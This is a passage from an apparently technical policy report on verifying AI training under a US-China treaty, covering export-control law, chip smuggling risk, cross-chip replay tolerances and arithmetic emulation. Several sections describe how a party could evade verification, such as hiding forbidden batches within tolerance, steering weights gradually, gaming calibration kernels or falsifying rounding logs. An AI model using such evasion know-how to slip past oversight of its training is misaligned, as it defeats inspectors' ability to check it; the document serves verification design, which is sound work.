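| 600 H100s or H200s | 9.5 million | No |
| 600 B200s | 21.6 million | Yes |
| Three clusters of 600 H100s | 28.4 million | Yes |

Data centres count as one if they share workloads over a network. Three sealed clusters in separate cities might therefore count separately, but three in the same building would not.

It isn't clear whether a replay counts as computing "for" a Chinese company. If the facility replays an American run so that the Chinese government can check it, no Chinese company gets anything. If it replays a Chinese developer's run, it is briefly training that developer's model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering remote access used to train models that Chinese organisations then receive. Nobody receives the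 model in a sealed replay, so the rule may not apply, but a cautious operator would want BIS to confirm that in writing.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule when their use changes. An operator therefore couldn't avoid the question by buying the chips for something else and converting the site later. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by telling a company directly that a particular use is too risky.

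Keeping Ascends in the same building would raise the earlier problem again, because General Prohibition Ten applies in third countries. An operator that broke it could face a fine of about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and could lose the right to receive American goods, which would end its supply of Nvidia chips. But China's commerce ministry said after the May 2025 guidance that anyone who helped to carry it out might be breaking Chinese law. A neutral operator could therefore risk breaking Chinese law if it refused Ascends on American advice, or American law if it accepted them. It would need written assurances from both governments before it ordered any chips.

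### Using the other side's chips remotely

Remote access from abroad is a poor way to run the inspection itself, because the inspector can't be sure which machine is responding and a sealed replay room has no outside connection. It is more useful for preparation that doesn't require anyone's secret weights, such as learning how a chip rounds, porting kernels, or running the public models needed to set error limits.

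Chinese engineers could do much of this work on a modest number of rented Nvidia chips. A hundred B200s come to 3.6 million TPP, well under the threshold of 12 million. That threshold appears to cover all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, though, so the inspectorate would have to choose one with few other Chinese customers. The rule controls exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to apply to chips that have never left the United States. A Chinese inspectorate renting chips in Virginia might face fewer legal obstacles than one renting them in Malaysia.

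The rule's reach is open to dispute. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests BIS thought it needed new powers. The House has passed that bill but the Senate has not. BIS now argues that renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A court may reject that reading. Treaty parties would do better to state what inspectors may do than to rely on an interpretation that has already changed once.

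An American inspector who rents Ascends in a Chinese data centre risks BIS counting the rental as "use" of the chips. The inspector would then need the same permission as for buying Ascends outright. The old advice on cloud computing concerned the company providing the service, so it doesn't settle the customer's position.

### What the inspectors' exemption covers

American export law already lets companies send some goods to international inspectors without a licence. This licence exception, known as GOV, covers nuclear safeguards, American government agencies, the agencies of cooperating governments, chemical weapons inspections and the International Space Station, according to eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026). The safeguards part covers goods sent for official use to the IAEA or its European counterpart,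 Euratom.

A new body that replayed training runs wouldn't fit any of these purposes. Even if the IAEA took on the job, advanced AI chips wouldn't qualify for use in China. BIS limits GOV for these chips to the part covering American government agencies and their staff when the destination is China or another restricted country, or when the recipient is based in China. The IAEA could probably receive Nvidia chips at its headquarters in Vienna, since Austria isn't a restricted destination, but it would need a licence to take them to a site in China.

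An American agency could probably ship Nvidia chips to its own inspectors in China, who could use them to replay the runs that Chinese companies still do on Nvidia hardware. Neither a Chinese agency nor an international one has an equivalent option. Chinese negotiators would be unlikely to accept a treaty that left this imbalance in place.

### How a new exemption could work

A nuclear rule is a better model than GOV because it limits how much can be exported. Laboratories need to send samples of uranium and plutonium, which are among the most tightly controlled materials in the world, abroad for the IAEA to analyse. *Export of IAEA safeguards samples*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, exempts these samples from licensing up to a combined 100 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235 per facility per year. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb,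 so a facility would need 80 years to export that much under the exemption.

A similar limit for chips would have to allow for more than the 600 that do the replaying. Adding 400 spares and 300 chips to open and examine under a microscope brings the total to 1,300 per generation. If they were all B200s, their combined TPP would be about 47 million, which is 0.4% of the combined TPP of the 750,000 H200s that Washington has already cleared for sale.

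BIS could probably write such an exception itself, as it does with other licence exceptions. But a House committee has passed the AI Overwatch Act, which would put the limits on chip sales into law, and the Senate included its own version in the annual defence bill. If Congress enacts either version, an exemption for inspectors might need an act of Congress.

The November rule leaves room for a deal. BIS has already exempted one use it considers low-risk, commercial recommendation systems such as those of shopping sites. BIS attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the expected leader of the American side in the AI dialogue with China. The officials who tightened the rules may therefore also negotiate exceptions to them.

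China would have to make matching changes. It would have to tell customs to admit the inspectors' chips, allow a state facility to run foreign chips, and promise not to restrict exports of the Ascend chips that American inspectors need.

### Could the exemption become a smuggling route?

American lawmakers have good reason to worry about this. The November rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Pao also describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres exported more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they served ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Both companies supplied computing through layers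 of subsidiaries and customers, so it was hard to tell who was using it.

A replay facility would be much easier to watch. It would have one purpose and no customers, and with inspectors from both sides on site, chips couldn't disappear a few at a time unnoticed.

The small number of chips is a weaker safeguard than it looks. A thousand B200s have slightly more raw speed than the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. A government that took over the facility would gain a cluster big enough to train a serious model, though far smaller than the clusters the leading companies now use. China would gain little from that while its companies can use billions of dollars' worth of Blackwells abroad. If the November rule cuts off that supply, the same thousand chips will be more useful to China.

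Requiring inspectors to return the chips is difficult because the company whose weights the servers have held won't want the servers to leave the building. Under the nuclear part of GOV, BIS expects the IAEA to destroy equipment it no longer needs or transfer it under the normal export rules.

Destroying the chips would satisfy both BIS and the company, but the facility could then no longer replay older runs exactly. The treaty would have to delay the destruction until the period for challenging those runs had closed.

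If the treaty collapses while one side's chips are in the other side's territory, the host government can keep them, even if the treaty has a return clause. The safest arrangement is to keep most of the chips in the country that already has them. Inspectors would replay American runs in the United States on chips bought there, and Chinese runs in China on Ascends taken from Chinese racks. The model weights would also stay in their own country. The inspectors would depend on the host's police and power supply, and the US government would still have to permit its own inspectors to handle Ascends.

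Most of the chips that had to cross a border would be the 300 or so of each generation that inspectors wanted to open in their own laboratories. An exemption for those is easier to defend, since the inspectors would destroy them. They could still study the design first, which both Nvidia and Huawei would dislike. But Chinese companies already have access to Blackwells abroad, and the May 2025 guidance tolerates taking Ascends apart.

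## Comparing results across chip families within a tolerance

An inspector that can't obtain the other side's chips can replay a run on its own chips and accept a result that comes close enough. The replay facility still starts from the committed checkpoint and uses the same batches, but it runs the steps on a different chip family. It then measures how far its final weights are from the declared ones, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a threshold τ:

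$$\frac{\lVert W' - W_{\text{end}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{end}} - W_{\text{start}} \rVert} \le \tau$$

W_start and W_end are the declared checkpoints at either end of the segment, and W′ is the result of the facility's replay. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by the distance the weights moved during the segment makes scores comparable across models. A score of 0 is an exact match, and a score of 1 means the replay ended as far from W_end as W_start was, so a tolerance near 1 would be useless.

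Hashes can't be used to measure how far apart the two final checkpoints are, so a device in the replay room has to read both in full. Reading two 10-terabyte checkpoints at 10 gigabytes a second takes about half an hour. The device also has to do arithmetic on the weights, so both sides will find it harder to trust than a chip that only compares two hashes.

### What to measure

Weights are the natural thing to compare because the next segment starts from them. However, the total distance between two sets of weights can hide a large error in a single weight. If rounding shifts each of a trillion weights by a similar small amount, the total (Euclidean) distance is about a million times that amount. If one weight were wrong by a million times the usual error, the total would grow by only about 40%. The facility should therefore record the largest single error as well.

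*OVIG* (2026) compares gradients instead. Its check replays training steps on a different accelerator and accepts differences within a boundary measured from honest runs. It argues that comparing only the end points, with one number for a whole segment, leaves a margin that an attacker can exploit, and that this margin grows with the length of the segment.

Training loss is the easiest result to compare but the weakest evidence, because two models with quite different weights can have the same average loss, and a small amount of forbidden training might barely change it.

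### Restarting from the committed checkpoint

Jia and colleagues measured how fast replay errors build up in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, for 78,000 steps, then retrained it from the same initial weights with the same batches. Only noise from the hardware and its low-level software could make the two runs differ. They divided the distance between the results by a reference distance, which is how far apart two models end up when different people train them independently from different random starts:

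| Length of the replay | Error, as a share of the reference distance |
|---|---|
| One step | 0.001 |
| The whole run | 0.955 |
| The whole run, with deterministic settings | 0.569 |

After a full run, the retrained model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Deterministic settings reduced the error but lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and they didn't help a larger classifier at all. Replaying one pass through the data (390 steps) at a time gave a smaller error than using deterministic settings over the whole run.

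Restarting works because the checkpoint that the facility loads already includes the rounding differences from earlier segments, so they can't count as a mismatch. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the recomputed weights stayed close to the recorded ones in every test but the error grew with the number of steps in each block.

The threshold has to be above the largest honest error and well below the reference distance. *Proof-of-Learning* suggests setting it at the average size of a few training updates or letting the law fix a range. For a treaty, the distance between unrelated models is far too high an upper limit, because a party that slipped some forbidden batches into its run would end up much closer to the honest result than an unrelated model would.

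Suppose a party secretly swaps one batch in a segment of 1,000 steps. If every step has the same length and the steps point in unrelated directions, the segment moves the weights by about √1,000, or 32, step lengths. Swapping one step moves the end point by about √2, or 1.4, step lengths, so the score is roughly 1.4/32, or 0.04. In a segment of 100 steps it would be 0.14. These figures are only a guide because real steps are related, but shorter segments make a swap stand out more and leave less time for drift between the chips to grow.

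Shorter segments need more checkpoints. A run with 10,000 segments and 10-terabyte checkpoints produces 100 petabytes, and segments a tenth as long would produce an exabyte. The party could store one checkpoint in ten and commit only to the hashes of the rest. If the inspector chose a segment whose starting checkpoint was not stored, the party would recompute that checkpoint on its own chips from the last stored one before it, and the result would have to match the committed hash. This requires the party's own training to be deterministic.

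### Tests between Nvidia chips

The most detailed experiments with different chips cover only inference. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one GPU can check text that another produced. Once every 32 tokens, the method saves the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The checker recomputes those values and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its power of two. It also compares the remaining digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.

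Honest runs on Nvidia's A100 and its RTX 4090 gaming card differed in at most 20 exponents. Using different attention kernels raised the maximum to 28, so the kernel mattered more than the card. This is a problem for replay between chip families, which always changes the kernels. A secretly altered prompt changed at least 67 exponents, and a different model at least 125. The method made no mistakes in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose its limit after seeing the honest errors, so the tests don't independently confirm that it works. They also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, and a treaty inspector would care about that kind of change.

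*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens (words or parts of words) that a language model picks. The model chooses each token partly at random, but if the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they choose the same token more than 98% of the time. When the choices differ, the method scores how close the checker's model came to choosing the provider's token, and averages the scores over many tokens.

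The threshold depends on which honest setups the checker includes. Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from A100s and H200s with different ways of splitting the model across chips. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the pooled honest range was so wide that the standard score could not reliably detect a small increase in sampling randomness, though it could when both sides used the same H200 setup.

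Another test used compressed fingerprints of the model's internal values to detect a provider that saved memory by storing part of the model's working data in 8 bits. To do this almost without error on the same model, the checker needed 0.375 bytes of fingerprint per token when both sides used H200s, and 30 bytes when the provider used A100s. The check therefore needed 80 times as much fingerprint data when the provider used a different generation of Nvidia chip.

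One honest program produced differences as large as the 8-bit shortcut did, so Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the honest pool. Treaty parties would find it harder to exclude an honest program. If a developer trains with unusual kernels, either the parties have to widen the tolerance for everyone or the developer has to change its software.

### Error limits for single operations

The checker can also compare one operation at a time. It takes the party's recorded inputs to an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, repeats the operation, and compares the outputs. Drift from earlier operations doesn't carry over, because each comparison starts from the party's recorded inputs.

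Rounding theory gives a limit on how wrong an honest chip can be. Let u be the largest relative error from rounding once, which is about 0.00000006 in 32-bit arithmetic. *DTX* (2026), which describes a design for a training accelerator, gives worst-case limits for sums that a chip adds one term after another and for sums that it adds in pairs, like a knockout tournament. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, add a tighter limit that holds with at least 99.93% confidence if rounding errors behave randomly. For a sum of K = 4,096 terms whose sizes, ignoring signs, add up to 1, the limits are:

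| How the chip adds | Limit | Value in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, worst case | (K − 1)u | 0.00024 |
| One after another, 99.93% confidence | about 4u√K | 0.000015 |
| In pairs, worst case | u log₂K | 0.0000007 |

A tolerance loose enough for adding numbers one by one is more than 300 times too loose for a chip that adds them in pairs. *DTX* therefore recommends a limit based on the chip's actual order of addition, checked against an independent calculation in higher precision. An inspector would need to know the order in which the other side's chips add.

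Theoretical limits on rounding error can be correct but too generous, because rounding errors mostly cancel out. Yao and colleagues also measured the errors directly by running each model on 50 inputs across four Nvidia GPUs (the RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and recording how much the outputs of each operation differed. For each operation, they kept the largest difference at every percentile and multiplied it by three for safety. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

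They then acted as the cheating party, adding small changes inside the model to make it choose a different word. The attack on Qwen3-8B succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts under the worst-case limits and up to 2.4% under the 99.93% limits. It never succeeded under the measured limits, even after they loosened those limits threefold. None of 1,000 honest inputs raised an alarm.

If a result falls outside the measured limits, the two sides split the computation in half, find the first half where their results differ, and split that again. In these tests they reached a single operation in 11 to 13 rounds, and the checker did 0.4 to 1.2 times the arithmetic of running the model once. If the theoretical limit doesn't settle the dispute, a committee repeats the operation and votes. This method relies on most of the committee being honest. Two rival states can't assume each other's honesty, so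 they would need neutral laboratories with both kinds of chip.

These experiments covered only forward passes in 32-bit arithmetic. Developers commonly train large models in BF16, whose rounding steps are 65,536 times coarser. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes inference checks in which BF16 errors were too large for a meaningful guarantee.

### Nvidia against Ascend

None of the experiments so far identifies a Chinese chip. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Chinese Ling 2.0 models, comes closer. The Ling team trained one model on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and on chips identified only as "non-Hopper". The difference in loss fluctuated around zero and on average stayed within a thousandth. The team concluded that the mismatch was too small to harm training. That is a reasonable test for a developer, but it gives little evidence of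 whether two sets of weights agree.

*TrainBridge* (2026) describes moving training programs from Nvidia's H100 to Huawei's Ascend 910C and speeding them up. In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, from random weights for 2,000 steps on eight chips of each kind. They accepted a faster Ascend program only if its final validation loss (the error on text kept out of training) was within 0.01 of the first Ascend version's. This limit compares the loss, not the weights, of two Ascend programs, so it is not a tolerance between chip families.

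Error limits measured on Nvidia chips may not hold for Huawei's Ascend chips. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) explains that the matrix units of the older Ascend 910A work only in 16 bits, so engineers have to approximate 32-bit products by combining several 16-bit ones. The rounding errors from that method differ in size and pattern from those of a chip with 32-bit matrix units.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose an inspectorate replays 10,000 honest segments a year (about 33 runs of 300 segments each) and will tolerate one false alarm. The threshold must be high enough that an honest segment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. If honest mismatches follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), that threshold is 3.7 standard deviations above their average, where a standard deviation is the typical spread around the average.

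Now suppose a party does something that makes the mismatch larger. The chance of catching it depends on how big the shift is compared with the honest spread:

| Increase in mismatch, in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm per cheating segment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 90% |

A party that shifted every segment by two standard deviations would still set off about 13 alarms in 300 replays. If it shifted only 1% of them that much, the chance of even one alarm in 300 replays would be about 12%, compared with 95% if the results were compared exactly.

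The inspectorate can detect more shifts if it treats an alarm as a reason to check further. If it accepts 100 false alarms a year, the threshold drops to 2.3 standard deviations, and it catches a shift of two standard deviations 37% of the time. It could then check each alarm one operation at a time, in higher precision.

The verifier can also average mismatches over several segments. The average of ten honest mismatches varies about a third as much as a single one, so a shift of two standard deviations in all ten would cross a threshold that honest results cross one time in 10,000 more than 99% of the time. This assumes the ten mismatches are independent, but segments of one run share the same kernels and layout, so they may all be off in the same way.

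### Long tails

Real mismatches are unlikely to follow the bell curve, because a distance can't be negative and drift multiplies from step to step. Quantities that grow this way tend to have a long upper tail, with occasional values far above the rest.

Suppose the logarithm of the mismatch is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two thirds of segments fall between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. A threshold set by assuming that the mismatch itself follows a bell curve would give about 74 false alarms a year instead of one. To get back to one, the inspectorate would have to raise the threshold to almost nine standard deviations above the average. It would then catch only about one in 2,000 cheating segments that shift the mismatch by two standard deviations.

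Ong and colleagues compared 8.2 million values from the last layer of a Llama model across two runs, and 91% had the same exponent in both. Most of the other exponents differed by one or two, and none differed by between 10 and 100, but 16,071 differed by 100 or more. These came from sums in which nearly equal numbers cancel, so one run can produce exactly zero and the other a tiny remainder. Such values are mostly among the smallest in the layer, so comparing only the 128 largest values removed all but one of these large differences.

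Discrete choices, such as which sub-networks a mixture-of-experts model uses, could cause similar jumps in training. Percentile-based thresholds don't assume a particular distribution, but they need enough data from honest runs to include the rare cases.

Capping extreme scores is another option. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens they needed by more than a factor of five. A low cap helps find small, steady changes but can hide a rare large error, so they recommend running several detectors with different caps side by side. A treaty inspector would want both low and high caps, since a tampered chip might produce only one error.

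### The room a tolerance leaves

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that early proof-of-learning schemes could be forged because they had to allow for hardware noise. With a tolerance of 0.01, a party could in principle hide a change worth 1% of each segment's movement. If these changes all pointed the same way, over 10,000 segments they would add up to the movement of 100 whole segments. Later training would probably undo some of this, but none of these experiments measures how much would survive. The attack that failed against the measured limits tried to change single words rather than slowly steer a model.

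One defence is to limit the total mismatch as well as the mismatch in each check. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that checks training on an untrusted GPU by repeating some steps in a protected part of an ordinary processor. It repeats each chosen step in 32-bit arithmetic, then in 64-bit if the mismatch is unusually large. Small mismatches count towards a limit for the whole run, so a party that always stays just under the per-step limit eventually exceeds the total, while an honest party stays well below it. The system also stops the run if too many steps remain ambiguous even in 64-bit. It rejects any step whose gradient is longer than the training rules allow, which limits what a party could gain from steps it doesn't repeat.

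A replay facility could also check whether the errors keep pointing in the same direction. Honest rounding differences should mostly point in unrelated directions, so their sum over 300 replays should be about 17 times the size of one, whereas deliberate steering in the same direction each time would add up to 300 times. The facility would have to store a running total as large as the model. A chip family that always rounds one way could also look like steering until tests on public models had measured its bias.

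The verdict should still be only pass or fail. Releasing the distances would help the party learn how large a deviation would pass, and would let a rigged machine leak more secret information. The budget and the running total would therefore have to stay inside the sealed room between replays.

Another remedy is to have the party log how its chips rounded certain numbers, which can remove the need for a tolerance.

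### Who measures honest runs

Karvonen and colleagues assume that the checker has a calibration set, meaning honest results from hardware it trusts. Rival states don't have one for each other's chips. Huawei knows how much results vary on its Ascend chips, and Nvidia knows the same about its GPUs.

Joint tests on public models would supply a tolerance, as paired measurements do for nuclear inspectors. For each test, the inspector would choose the model, the data and the random seeds. Each side would run the same training segment on its own chips and commit to its result before seeing the other's. Then each would replay the other's run.

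A party could cheat by using noisy kernels in the tests and precise ones in its real run, which would give it a much wider tolerance than it needs. The treaty should require the same kernels in both, confirmed by their hashes. The facility can also compare the mismatches in real runs with those in the tests. If the real ones are consistently smaller, the tolerance is too wide.

Rare false alarms take many tests to measure. If 1,000 honest tests raise no alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 false alarms in 10,000 segments. Measuring a 1-in-10,000 event directly takes well over 10,000 tests, and 10,000 full-size segments take as much computing as an entire training run. The parties would have to test smaller models and assume that the results hold for larger ones. That assumption is weakest for models that route text between sub-networks.

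Each side would also want to check the other's measurements itself, which takes far fewer chips than replaying whole runs. The Qwen3 comparison in *TrainBridge* needed only eight Ascends and eight Nvidia chips. American guidance already tolerates obtaining Ascends for testing, and Chinese engineers can rent modest numbers of Nvidia chips.

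## Reproducing one chip's exact arithmetic on another machine

If the comparison tolerates any difference in results, a developer has some room to cheat. An exact comparison is possible without the original make of chip if the developer records how its chips rounded certain numbers, or if the inspector emulates those chips in software.

### A log of close calls

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a rounding log. The developer computes each result in 64 bits and then rounds it to 32. When two chips add in different orders, their 64-bit results usually differ only in the last digits, so rounding removes the difference. But if the result falls almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one chip may round up and the other down. The developer therefore logs the direction, and the inspector's chip rounds the same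 way.

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the chips round to whole numbers:

| Developer's result | Log entry | Inspector's result | Inspector's own rounding | After reading the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.49, rounds to 7 | Down | 7.51 | 8 | 7 |
| 7.02, rounds to 7 | Ignore | 6.99 | 7 | 7 |
| 7.02, rounds to 7 | Down (a mistake) | 6.99 | 7 | 6 |

The last row shows why the developer can't log every rounding as up or down. When a result lies close to a whole number, the other chip's result may fall just on the other side of it, and an instruction to round down would then give the wrong number. So the developer writes "ignore" for any result within a threshold distance of the number it rounds to. If the threshold is a quarter of the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, the log works whenever the two chips' results differ by less than a quarter of a gap.

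Srivastava and colleagues raise the threshold where they can, because a higher threshold gives longer strings of "ignore", which compress well. For each kind of layer, they run random inputs on pairs of GPUs and collect the cases where the two round differently. They then find the highest threshold that would still have logged every case. This was 0.305 of a gap for convolutions (the main operation in image models), 0.465 for ordinary matrix layers and 0.499 for normalisation. The maximum is 0.5, so normalisation barely differs between chips, while some convolution results differed by about a fifth of a gap.

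A training step goes as follows:

1. The developer computes a layer's output in 64 bits.
2. It logs "down", "up" or "ignore" for every number in that output.
3. It rounds the output to 32 bits and passes it to the next layer.
4. It does the same for the gradients on the backward pass, then updates the weights.
5. At agreed intervals it hashes the weights.

The inspector repeats these steps on its own chips and changes its rounding wherever the log contradicts it.

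The tests used three Nvidia GPUs: the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from random weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on Shakespeare. The developer and inspector ended with identical weights in every pairing. When the researchers rounded to 32 bits without the log, the runs diverged. They also had to change how GPT-2 drew its random numbers, because PyTorch gave different numbers on different GPUs for the same seed once a request exceeded 40,960 values.

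### What the log costs

| For one training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log with five entries packed into each byte | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Corrections the inspector needed | About 25 | About 21 |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Developer's time with the log | 28 s | 11 s |
| Inspector's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |

A cryptographic proof of a single step for a smaller image model took 22 minutes, compared with 6 seconds for the log. The timings in the table probably leave out the slowdown from 64-bit arithmetic, because the baseline omits only the rounding and the disc writes and so may already include it. An H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed, and large models train mostly in 16 bits. Logging how a chip's 32-bit running sums round to 16 bits might be faster, but Srivastava and colleagues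 didn't test this. It would fail where large terms nearly cancel, because the two chips' sums could then differ by more than the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers.

Storage is a bigger problem. GPT-2's log for each step was less than 1/140 the size of a saved copy of its weights, but a step covered only 512 tokens, and the log grows with the number of tokens while a checkpoint stays the same size. GPT-2 needed about 43 kilobytes per token. A model with 60 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, would need about 53 times as much, or 2.3 megabytes. A step of 10 million tokens would then produce 23 terabytes of log, more than two 10-terabyte checkpoints, and a segment of 1,000 steps would produce 23 petabytes.

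The party could avoid storing most of the log by waiting until the inspector has chosen a segment, then rerunning that segment on its own chips and logging it. This works only if the party can reproduce its own run exactly, and the party would still have to compute in higher precision throughout the original run. The inspector used fewer than one in a million of the logged entries, so a party that could predict the inspector's rounding could send a far shorter list.

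The log also gives the party some control over the inspector's arithmetic. In the published algorithm, the inspector follows the log whenever its own rounding differs, even if the number isn't near the halfway point. A dishonest party could write "down" beside a number that clearly rounds up. The inspector should therefore follow the log only when its own 64-bit result is near the halfway point. The party could then influence only the rounding of those numbers.

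Srivastava and colleagues argue that a party could use those calls to choose among slightly different models, but not to plant a backdoor of its own design. The weights of two models trained on different GPUs differed by a distance of 1.1, compared with 133 for two models that saw the same data in a different order. But those were honest runs, and Srivastava and colleagues leave deliberate manipulation of the log to future work.

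### Finding out how a chip adds

An emulator needs no log, but its author has to know exactly how the chip computes, and chipmakers rarely publish that. Badash, Boneh and colleagues worked it out for Nvidia's matrix units in *Hawkeye* (2026) by feeding the units carefully chosen numbers.

One instruction on these units multiplies two 16 by 16 matrices and adds the result to a running total. Each entry of the result is a sum of 17 terms: the old total and 16 products. To find the order of addition, Badash and colleagues pick a group of terms and give them large values that cancel to zero, while the other terms stay tiny. They then run the sum again with the group set to zero. If the two answers match in every bit, the chip adds that group by itself before it adds the rest. There are only 131,072 possible groups, so a program can try them all.

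Chips of the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, add the running total and the first eight products together, then add the other eight products to the result. Chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, add all 17 terms at once.

Other tests measure the chip's internal precision. The sum 1 − 1 + x should equal x, but the chip loses x if it is too small to line up with the 1. The smallest power of two to survive on Ampere was 2^−24, and Hopper keeps one more bit. Values that are not whole multiples of this smallest step show how the chip rounds. One and a half steps came out as one step, and three quarters of a step came out as zero, so the chip drops the extra bits instead of rounding to the nearest step. Further tests cover very large and very small numbers.

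Badash and colleagues then wrote a program for ordinary processors that follows the same rules. It covers three generations of Nvidia chip and three number formats. They report a 100% success rate in reproducing 4096 by 4096 matrix products, though the accuracy test they describe in detail used 100,000 random 16 by 16 products.

Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, did similar work on eleven Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 of 2017 to the B200. They built a first model of each chip's arithmetic from targeted tests, compared it with the real chip on 10 million random inputs, and corrected it until no mismatch remained. An expert still has to study each mismatch and guess its cause.

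### An example that doesn't fit

Badash and colleagues open with a sum of four products, 65504 + 0.001 − 65504 + 0.001, whose true value is about 0.002. They report that an A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0. But they also found that the L40S's generation, Ada Lovelace, has the same structure as the A100's, Ampere, so the two chips should agree.

Their own model of the A100 gives 0. All four products fall in the first group of eight, so the chip aligns them to the largest, 65504, and drops everything below 2^−9 (about 0.00195). Both 0.001 terms are smaller than that, so they disappear, and the two large terms cancel.

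Their model of the H100 keeps one more bit, so its smallest step here is 0.00098. It cuts each 0.001 to 0.00098, for a total of 0.00195, which rounds to 0.0020. The A100 figure may therefore have come from an H100, or from a kernel that didn't use the matrix unit. Cankaya found that a whole model gives different results on an A100 and an L40S, but Nvidia's library may have used different kernels for the two chips.

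### Emulating a whole model

The emulator that Cankaya published in June 2026 covers the matrix products and the other computations in an inference pass. It runs on ordinary processors and reproduces Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters and 36 layers.

To copy the circuits that approximate exponentials and reciprocals, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through them and saved the answers. The table for exponentials takes up 4 gigabytes. The emulator also rounds once instead of twice where the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one instruction.

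The source code of CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source matrix library, shows the order in which its kernels add numbers. Nvidia's cuBLAS library is closed, so Cankaya used one of cuBLAS's query functions to list the kernel it selects for each matrix shape. Each kernel followed one of four orders of addition.

| What Cankaya compared | Chips | Numbers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, CUTLASS kernels, up to 8,000 tokens | A100, L40, H100 | None |
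| Attention block, 4,000 tokens | A100 | None of 71 million |
| Whole model, 32 and 250 tokens | A100 | None |
| Single blocks, cuBLAS kernels, 250 to 4,000 tokens | A100, L40S, H100 | None |
| Single block, cuBLAS kernels, 100 tokens | H100 | 37.9% of one layer's output |

The last row comes from the proprietary kernels for short inputs, which Cankaya hasn't modelled. Using the wrong kernel causes as much error as using the wrong chip. When the emulator modelled CUTLASS but the L40 was running cuBLAS, up to 71% of the numbers in one layer's output were wrong, typically by one or two units in the last binary place.

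The inspected party has to record the weights and the same chip, software and layout settings that a matched replay facility would need. The only recorded item that changes during inference is the batch size, one whole number per pass. If the server mixes new prompts with answers in progress, the party also has to record which are which and how long each one is.

When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 without emulation, changing the batch size moved the results by only 1.08 times the ordinary difference between the two chips. A check that tolerates the ordinary difference would therefore probably miss extra sequences hidden in a batch. An exact comparison using an emulator would usually expose them.

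### Chips from other makers

The method also works on AMD chips. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) modelled three generations of AMD accelerator, from the MI100 to the MI300X. Their software matched the chips on 10 million random sets of inputs. In half precision, the MI100 adds four products at a time without dropping any bits, then rounds once to the nearest number. An earlier study had wrongly concluded from a few well-chosen tests that the chip kept only three extra bits.

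Nobody seems to have published a similar model of Huawei's Ascend chips. According to *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026), each element of the matrix unit takes in 256 bits at a time, which is 16 numbers in a 16-bit format or 64 in a 4-bit one. With 16 products, the test for the order of addition should work on an Ascend as it does on an Nvidia chip. With 64, there are more than 10^19 possible groups, so engineers would have to guess the likely ones, unless the chip adds such small numbers exactly, in which case the order doesn't matter.

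The rounding log is poorly suited to some Ascend chips because it requires higher-precision arithmetic. According to *SGEMM-cube*, approximating 32-bit products on the older 910A cuts its peak speed from 256 to 85 trillion operations a second.

### What training adds

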